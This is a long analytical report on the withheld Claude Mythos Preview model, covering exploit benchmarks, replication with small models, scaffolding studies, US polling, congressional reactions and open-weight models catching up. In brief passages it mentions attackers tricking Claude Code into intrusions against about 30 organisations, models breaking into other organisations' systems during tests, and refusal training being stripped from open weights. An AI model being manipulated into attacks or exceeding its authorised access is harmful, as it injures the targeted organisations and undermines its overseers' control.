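ExploitBench tests how well a model can exploit a software flaw that it does not have to find. The model receives a flawed version of V8, the software that runs the code of web pages in the Chrome browser, together with the repair for that flaw, and has to build an exploit. The benchmark covers 41 real flaws and awards up to 16 points for each, depending on how much control the exploit gains. Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, a public model that Anthropic released seven weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. The best Chinese model, GLM-5.2, scored 21.4.

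Mosk credits these figures to OpenAI and to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, and describes ExploitBench as one of CAISI's tests. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, attributes the benchmark to Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The post also says that Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the results to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. The check on the scores published with the benchmark was therefore partly independent, because outsiders wrote the test and inspected the records, and computer programs did the scoring, but Anthropic ran its own model.

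The size of the lead depends on the setup. According to the news site The Decoder, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 points when the testers sent it occasional prompts to keep going or wrap up, and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51. That is about 62% against 34%, a wider gap than in Mosk's figures. Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control, the ability to run any code, on 21 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so on two, and only with a proprietary set of supporting tools. Lee reported that Mythos Preview had carried out a plan that he and another expert had once discussed and dismissed as too complex.

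These results weaken Groves's objection, because ExploitBench keeps V8's main protection switched on. They also weaken Newport's suggestion that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. In *ExploitGym*, an academic benchmark of 898 real flaws, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran both Claude models here too, and the testers switched the protections off for these figures. Still, Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model from two months earlier, though its lead over GPT-5.5 was much smaller.

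Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Seven months is a large lead for a single model, but a model this capable would still have arrived before the end of the year if the trend had continued.

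There is no comparable test for finding flaws. The large companies with access reported far more vulnerabilities after the launch, but they also had a great deal of free use of the model to search for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if used as much. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

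The least flattering result came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer wrote that he saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is also one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left for even a much better tool to find.

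Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview is probably better at finding flaws because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. The model can often confirm a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it, which saves human experts from checking. This is useful but less dramatic than the announcement suggested. But the model's ability to exploit flaws improved greatly, and this was the change Swire expected to matter.

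### Small public models and the same flaws

Anthropic's announcement would be much less impressive if anybody could have found the same flaws with a cheap public model. Within days, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE published evidence that they could have. AISLE sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities and uses models from several developers, so it benefits if customers believe that the surrounding system matters more than the model. But Fort published full transcripts, which let others check his results.

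In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes isolating the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had announced and giving it to small, cheap models. All eight models tested on a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD recognised it. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the whole problem and proposed essentially the right fix, but another, Qwen3 32B, classified the code as robust.

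Fort gave the small models a lot of help. He showed them the flawed function itself, and for FreeBSD he explained what it did and which of its inputs came from the network. In some cases he also hinted at the kind of error to consider. Mythos Preview had to find the code within an entire operating system, which was the hard part. Fort acknowledged that his test does not show that small models can find and exploit such a flaw unaided.

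A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models three times each on both versions. The table also includes his grades for their analyses of the OpenBSD flaw.

| Model | Flagged the flawed FreeBSD code | Cleared the repaired code | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
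| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B- |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

The models flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. A model that calls almost everything vulnerable will recognise every real flaw, so the perfect score on the original test means much less. An operating system contains a huge number of harmless functions, and people would have to check every false alarm. GPT-OSS-120b is the exception, but three runs on one function are not much evidence even for that model.

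Fort also asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They reasoned competently about whether it was exploitable, but none found Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest step. Some proposed alternatives that Fort found plausible, but he did not try them. He accepted that Mythos Preview's real advantage might be this kind of invention, which agrees with the ExploitBench results.

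The finding lost its qualifications as it spread. Newport cited Fort's experiment and a statement by the head of Hugging Face as two independent results. A reader commented that they were the same experiment. The wording Newport quoted from the statement does match Fort's summary almost exactly, except that Newport's account leaves out the step in which Fort isolated the relevant code.

Fort had a reasonable answer to the complaint that he had helped the models. Anthropic's setup also helped Mythos Preview by ranking the files worth examining and checking suspected flaws automatically, so a good system can do much of what he had done by hand. Fort then tested this in *System Over Model* with a simple program that has cheap models scan all the core code of FreeBSD and OpenBSD. He reported that it found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone picking out the code.

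clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* recounts an outsider's attempt to repeat this with two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, although a re-run qualified that result. Anyone repeating a known discovery also has an advantage over the person who made it, because they already know which of the reported flaws is real.

Fort's work makes it likely that cheap models can do much of the work of finding flaws if experts build a good system around them. The security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar point in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), where he wrote that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good but needed more "scaffolding" from its user. Fort's results don't contradict what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview's strength, but they do make the model less unusual at finding flaws, which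 reduces what Anthropic can achieve by withholding it.

### How much of the ability belongs to the model

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, measured how much scaffolding contributes. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine vulnerabilities in it. They built a search system around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, smaller than GPT-2, adding pattern-matching rules, hand-written test inputs and a crash detector. The complete system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

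The researchers then switched off the hand-made parts. The model found none of the nine flaws by the strict measure, which required it to produce an input that made the program crash at the flaw. It found two by a looser measure, which required it only to point at the right line of code, and it named the type of flaw correctly for only one. The conventional tools had produced almost all of the complete system's results, and the one success that the researchers credited to the model duplicated another component's finding.

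They had improved the system over five versions using the same nine flaws, so they acknowledge that the perfect score shows little about how it would do on other software. The difference between nine and zero is more informative, because the model and the program stayed the same. A headline such as "tiny model finds every flaw" can therefore be badly wrong about the model even when it accurately describes the whole system.

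Both sides can use this result. Sceptics can say that Anthropic's discoveries also came from a model working with a system, and that the announcement gave the model most of the credit. Riegler and colleagues cite a project called AgentFlow, in which an automatically improved system ran an open-weight model on 192 graphics processors for a week and found ten unknown vulnerabilities in a major browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. But the 1.2-billion-parameter model was nearly useless without expert help, so an attacker without expertise would gain far more from a model that needs little help. Riegler and colleagues agree that this is true of the typical attacker, but reply that policy mostly targets state-backed groups and organised criminals, who can build such systems. They tested only one size of model, so they cannot say how much of the system a larger model could replace. They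 consider restricting access to models necessary but insufficient.

Their paper also gives a reason to check how a test is scored. In a separate experiment, they made 225 attempts to get harmful help from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and an AI judge rated 40% of them as successful. One of the researchers read the supposed successes and found no usable harmful content in any. The judge had often mistaken a well-organised refusal for compliance. ExploitBench avoids this problem because its programs check whether the exploit works.

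### Motive and truth

Many skeptics argued that Anthropic must be exaggerating how dangerous the model's abilities were, because the company gains from a reputation for powerful and responsibly managed AI. As with GPT-2, a wish for publicity does not make a warning false. But a motive to exaggerate does make the decision to withhold the model weaker evidence of danger, and probability theory can show by how much.

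Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts with even odds that Mythos Preview is as dangerous as Anthropic says. The reader thinks Anthropic would be 90% likely to withhold a dangerous model and 30% likely to withhold a harmless one, because withholding a harmless model loses revenue. Under Bayes' rule, once Anthropic withholds the model, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

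A more cynical reader thinks the company loses little by withholding a model and gains publicity, so there is an 80% chance it would withhold even a harmless one. For this reader, the decision to withhold raises the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

The right second figure for Anthropic is debatable. The company gave up general sales for a time and gave away free use, which favours a lower figure. But it also received enormous publicity and put its model inside some of the world's largest companies, which could pay for it later. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it could not have served everyone anyway, so it gave up even less by withholding the model. A figure closer to 80% than to 30% seems reasonable.

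Even for the cynical reader, the probability that the model is dangerous rises slightly. It would fall below 50% only if Anthropic were more likely to withhold a harmless model than a dangerous one, which none of the critics has argued. Readers who distrust Anthropic's motives can therefore reasonably ignore its decision, but their distrust isn't evidence that the model is weak.

Test results can bring the two readers closer together. If an outside test produces a result that is four times as likely with a dangerous model as with one that is not, the trusting reader's estimate that the model is dangerous rises from 75% to 92%, and the cynical reader's rises from 53% to 82%. The gap between them shrinks from 22 percentage points to about 10, although they still disagree about why Anthropic withheld the model.

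## What surveys and political responses show about public trust

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in them, while 74% had not so much or none at all. Yet 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a danger that some of those leaders also talk about.

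A developer that withholds a model tells the public that the model is dangerous and that the company has it under control. Americans seem more willing to believe the first claim than the second. However, the polls measure these beliefs only roughly, and the beliefs are easily confused with approval of withholding a model or support for government control. The polls discussed here covered only the United States, so they can't show whether people in other countries feel the same way.

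### Danger, trust and government control

Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Anthropic (2026) found the same order in a much larger survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, which YouGov conducted online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. More respondents worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Withholding a model from customers mainly addresses misuse, the more common fear, and does much less to address the concerns of the third of Americans who worry more about the model itself.

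On trust, the results of Anthropic's survey were even worse for AI companies than Quinnipiac's. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. The federal government and international bodies got 20% each, and independent experts got 43%. Anthropic paid for the survey and had little to gain from this result, which makes it more believable. Quinnipiac asked a different question in a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, before the Mythos announcement. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 5% believed that organisations representing their interests were leading AI development.

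Far more people want the government to regulate AI than trust it to do so. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make the decisions. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. About 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The word "independent" may have increased support, since people trust independent experts much more than politicians.

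Support for independent standards extends beyond people who are worried about AI or distrust the companies developing it. Quinnipiac found that 25% of Americans were not concerned about human survival. If 86% of all Americans want independent standards, at least 11% must be unconcerned and still want them, which is nearly half of the unconcerned group. Similarly, of the 24% of Americans who trust the companies' leaders, a group equal to at least 10% of all Americans must also want outsiders to set standards for them. The totals for concern (73%) and distrust (74%) are almost equal, but they don't show whether the same people gave both answers.

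### The questions closest to containment

None of these questions asks whether people approve of withholding a finished model, or whether they believe a developer that promises to contain one.

Quinnipiac's question about trust in AI leaders comes closest to the second, but it measures general opinion of a group of executives. A respondent could distrust Sam Altman of OpenAI and still believe that his engineers know how to isolate a computer, or think Dario Amodei of Anthropic is honest but wrong about what his company can control. The question also groups together companies with different records and does not separate fear of theft from fear that a model will escape.

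The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of 1,277 adults in an online Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. A question about precautions is closer to containment than one about people, but "serious harm to society" can also include unemployment or false news. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found that people tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own.

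There is better evidence that the public believes in the ability Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents, including majorities of both parties' supporters, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face by then, and that disclosure may have influenced the answers more than anything Anthropic said in April.

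The survey questions closest to approval of withholding are about slowing or pausing development. They are a poor guide because a company can withhold one model while it trains a stronger one. Someone who wants a pause might welcome withholding as a first step, or might object that the company still has the dangerous model and can keep using it.

### How wording changes the answers

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on what other answers a survey offers. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey for Politico in which Public First questioned 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September. Of these, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. This survey did not offer a slowdown, so many people who would have chosen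 one probably chose the pause.

Support was higher still for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it in a September poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The question combined the pause with the ban and specified the pause's purpose and when it would end, which probably made the bill easier to support. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, so citing any one of these polls alone could give a different impression of public opinion.

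The same thing happens with extinction. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of it. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned, but that includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned, and 38% were very concerned. In Politico's poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and 20% saw a significant risk, for a total of 37%, while another 26% saw a moderate risk. About a third of Americans or slightly more seem seriously alarmed, and many others will express some worry if a question allows for it.

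Pollsters also get different results depending on whether they let people avoid taking sides. When Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's impact on society, 39% called it negative, 11% called it positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. A few weeks later, ABC's poll, also by Ipsos, found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, with almost nobody undecided. Annenberg let people answer that good and bad effects would be equal, and 35% did. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by more than three to one in the Reuters poll and by about four to three in ABC's, so by that measure the public looks more hostile when people can stay undecided.

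When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI safely and responsibly and keeping the American lead over other countries, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose the lead. In the CBS survey of the same week, most people said the United States had to develop AI faster than China. People apparently want both, and only the Reuters/Ipsos question required them to choose.

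### Differences between the parties

The gap between the parties is small on some questions and large on others. The figures below are percentages of each group.

| Statement | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should be involved in AI | 79 | 69 | 68 | Anthropic |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 61 | 58 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
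| AI is bad for society | 63 | 58 | 47 | The Pulse of NH |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40 | 34 | 24 | The Pulse of NH |
| Support for the Sanders and Casar bill | 72 | 70 | 63 | Common Dreams |

Republicans are less alarmed and more hopeful than Democrats, but most still want more regulation than there is now. The share of people who expect extinction again depends on how the question is worded. In Politico's poll, which grouped people by their 2024 vote, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The sides differed more over a pause, which 58% of the left and 44% of the right favoured.

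### Opinion before and after the Mythos announcement

Annenberg happened to survey Americans both before and after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The first round ran from 17 February to 20 March, and the second ran in June and July, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Of the 1,320 people in the second round, 1,241 had also taken part in the first.

Views on AI changed very little. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65.4% to 67.9%, and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 41.9% to 39.5%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The survey could detect a real shift, since it found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by almost 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 17.

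The July break-ins had little visible effect on answers to the broadest questions. Quinnipiac found that 55% of respondents in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who saw a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. But NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September poll a margin of error of 3 points, which makes the margin on a difference between two such polls about 4, so the increase may be only sampling error.

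None of this isolates the effect of a developer's warning on what people think of its product. To measure that effect, researchers would have to tell a random half of participants that a company had withheld a model, then ask all of them how capable and safe they thought it was. Comparing March with July doesn't isolate the effect either, because many other things happened in between. In September, 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, so the autumn polls mostly surveyed people who had already heard the warnings.

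### Washington before the November report

Members of Congress took Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview seriously from the start. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April House roundtable where many members voiced worry about the model. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits. Others were more cheerful, and a Missouri Republican compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek.

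After OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, some House Democrats asked for explanations and records. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that 19 members, led by Reps. Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez, asked Speaker Mike Johnson on 10 August for open hearings with Altman and Amodei. On the same day, Casar and other members wrote to both men for details, and complained to Amodei that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs. The companies answered, but Casar said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had been as open as the members had asked.

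In September President Trump rejected Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, arguing that America should lead the race, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". At the end of the month he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies and encouraged what he called "self-policing". Self-policing depends on trust in the companies' leaders, and 24% of Americans trusted them that month. His support for self-policing also puts him at odds with many Republican voters, although they are the group most likely to share his optimism about AI.

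Divisions in Congress did not simply follow party lines. Republican senator Josh Hawley chaired the subcommittee that heard Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, on 30 September. Kokotajlo says in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. But two weeks earlier, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) had reported that members did not agree on what to do.

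In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. They read the result as a mandate to address AI policy. But the question combined two subjects, and some of those voters may have been thinking about data centres rather than AI policy. Annenberg had found opinion moving on data centres but hardly at all on AI regulation.

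### The response to the report of 24 November

Mills's report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI considered unreleased models too dangerous to release therefore came out during Congress's last weeks under Republican control. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) collected the first reactions. Casar called the report as important as the previous day's news from the chipmaker Nvidia, which had just reinstated its chief executive after a scandal. He wrote that "the American people deserve to hear directly from these employees sounding the alarm." Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii objected to delay, calling it "absolutely indefensible to say 'we will take this up next year'" when the risks were imminent.

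Mills's report relied on anonymous sources, a weakness that Casar's request addresses. Members could question employees under oath about what they had seen and compare their answers with the companies' statements. Schatz went further and treated the alarm as reason enough to act.

Others mocked the report. The blog Freedom Bunker opened its account with "AI FUD is back", where FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt used as a sales technique. It pointed out that the report came days after Anthropic had raised $94 billion in a record stock market flotation, while both companies were lobbying rivals to accept shared limits. It also repeated the charge that such scares protect a trillion-dollar industry from competitors. The investor David Sacks had already accused Anthropic's allies of wanting the government to control "all the models and all the chips". These posts and articles show which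 arguments were circulating, but not how many people believed them. The polls described above can't show that either, because they all predate the report.

Fear-selling explains this report less well than it explains the Mythos announcement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview itself and chose what to publish about it. The November claims came from employees, some of whom distrusted their own executives, and few companies would choose to advertise themselves that way.

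The charge about competitors is harder to dismiss, because a company can sincerely fear its models and still prefer rules that suit it. One way to judge the charge is by the rules the company asks for. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Amodei asked for government power to halt the development of dangerous models, and for a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use their latest models to train new ones. Those rules would bind the leading companies first. But Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* notes that Anthropic had also proposed a safety bill that applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake.

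Tom's Hardware also quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, though he dismissed the fears as a distraction. Nvidia sells the chips that train these models, so he has a commercial reason to understate the danger. Anthropic may also have a commercial reason to overstate it.

Schatz did get proposals quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress by 4 December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally, so it would cover the models in Mills's report. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats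 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

The new Senate will have 56 Democrats, so a bill will need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes it, supporters will need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republicans in the House to override him. Casar's request is much easier to meet, because from January a Democratic committee chair can call the employees to testify without asking the president.

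## How quickly others reach a withheld capability

The bills before Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, but like a company's own decision to withhold one, a block would not stop other developers from reaching the same capability. AISI published its tests of a comparable OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, on 30 April 2026, 23 days after the Mythos announcement. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview.

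### Rival developers

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored about the same on these tests. AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level exercises, and its two scores for that model differ by more than the scores of the two models do. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and Mythos Preview finished 3. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had passed only 52.4% of the expert tasks, so GPT-5.5 was itself a large improvement.

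The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, any company that builds a good enough programming model will end up with one that can hack, even if it doesn't copy Anthropic or want that ability.

Only a few companies can afford to train such a model, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on its own machines. Mosk notes that the public version restricted high-risk cyber work and that OpenAI offered a less restricted version only to vetted security professionals. Because most attackers could use GPT-5.5 only through OpenAI's filters, Axios was premature in concluding that defenders' promised head start over them was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 was also only a partial substitute for Mythos Preview because it was much worse at writing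 exploits.

### Open weights

Far more people can use open weights than can train a frontier model, and the developer cannot filter what they do. On 16 June, 70 days after the Mythos announcement, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved writing exploits. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse.

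GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, 21.4 to 57.2, and also trailed it on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, 39.3 to 65.6. CAISI built and ran its own version of ExploitBench, so those scores do not depend on Anthropic testing its own model. Some early reports had made GLM-5.2 sound like a full replacement for Mythos Preview. *Chinese AI lab says it can match Anthropic's all-poweful Claude Mythos* (Mirchandani, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tasks. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cited two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, that found it level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities.

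Both sets of results can be right. The favourable reports mostly concerned finding flaws, which cheap models already did fairly well in Fort's experiments. ExploitBench measures the next step in an attack, which is exploiting a flaw after it has been found.

A month later, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's earlier test. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. However, it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before April.

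By the end of September, Anthropic itself thought that an open model, Z.ai's next model GLM-5.3, had caught up with the one Anthropic had withheld. It also criticised GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). The report appeared 176 days after the Mythos announcement, just under the six months that Anthropic had given as its shortest forecast.

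### Copying, theft and borrowed access

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It requires enough computing power to train a large model and enough access to the stronger model to collect many answers. Outsiders therefore cannot distil a model they cannot use, and a model is hard to distil if access is limited to a few hundred organisations.

The two best-known cases from 2026 are still allegations. Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked. The claim about Opus 4.8 is doubtful because Mosk gives its release date as 28 May, which left Z.ai only 19 days to collect the model's answers, train on them and release GLM-5.2. Z.ai could have used the answers for some late refinements, but hardly for most of the training.

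The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. The article suggests this could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that copied Fable's answers would get plenty of material on general knowledge and programming but very little on exploits.

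If this explanation is correct, filters protect a capability from copying as well as from misuse. A simpler explanation is that open models may be weaker at long, difficult work. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 also scored only 41.7 against 80.1 for Mythos Preview at rewriting software tools in another programming language, which no filter blocks. The timing also casts some doubt on Kratsios's accusation. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for about three weeks of that time.

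Theft needs a capable intruder or a disloyal employee, so state agencies are the most likely to manage it. Theft is also the route with the least public evidence. Commey includes it among the ways an attacker can get a substitute, but the developers themselves published all five models whose releases he documents. The absence of thefts among those cases is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model, because both the thief and the victim would have reasons to keep quiet.

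Attackers can also use a model that someone else hosts. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attacking about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers lost the model's help once Anthropic noticed them, but they could have kept using a model with open weights.

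Companies can also get hosted access through intermediaries. Anthropic already refused to serve China, but in September 2025 it extended the ban to majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. Until then, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could presumably have become a customer legally.

In Commey's model, closing one route may gain little time because the attacker uses whichever route opens first. If the routes are independent and each has a constant rate, the rates add up. As an invented example, his total of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers could be split into 0.50 from rivals and open weights, 0.25 from distillation and borrowed access, and 0.20 from theft. A developer that made theft impossible would then reduce the total to 0.75 and lengthen the average wait from 12.6 months to 16.

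### The measured lags

Evaluators measure how far an open model is behind by finding a closed model with about the same score and counting the months between the two releases. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them ten times on The Last Ones. It concluded in July that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a newer Epoch AI estimate by Barry, covers GLM-5.3.

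| Open model | What the test covers | Closed model with a similar score | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated networks | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 | AISI |
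| GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks combined | Closed frontier of the time | 6 to 7 | Barry |

AISI's summary figure of a 4 to 7 month lag leaves out the worst result for open models in its tests. On the simulated networks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyber skills even when new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

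Estimates of the lag for AI in general also vary. Epoch AI puts it at about four months. According to the website Signal and Syntax, CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview depends heavily on the test. On a well-known set of doctoral-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 and Mythos Preview 92.9, which is no real difference. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. In the summer, open-weight models were still far from catching up on the capability that Anthropic was worried about, although results like the science scores could support The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

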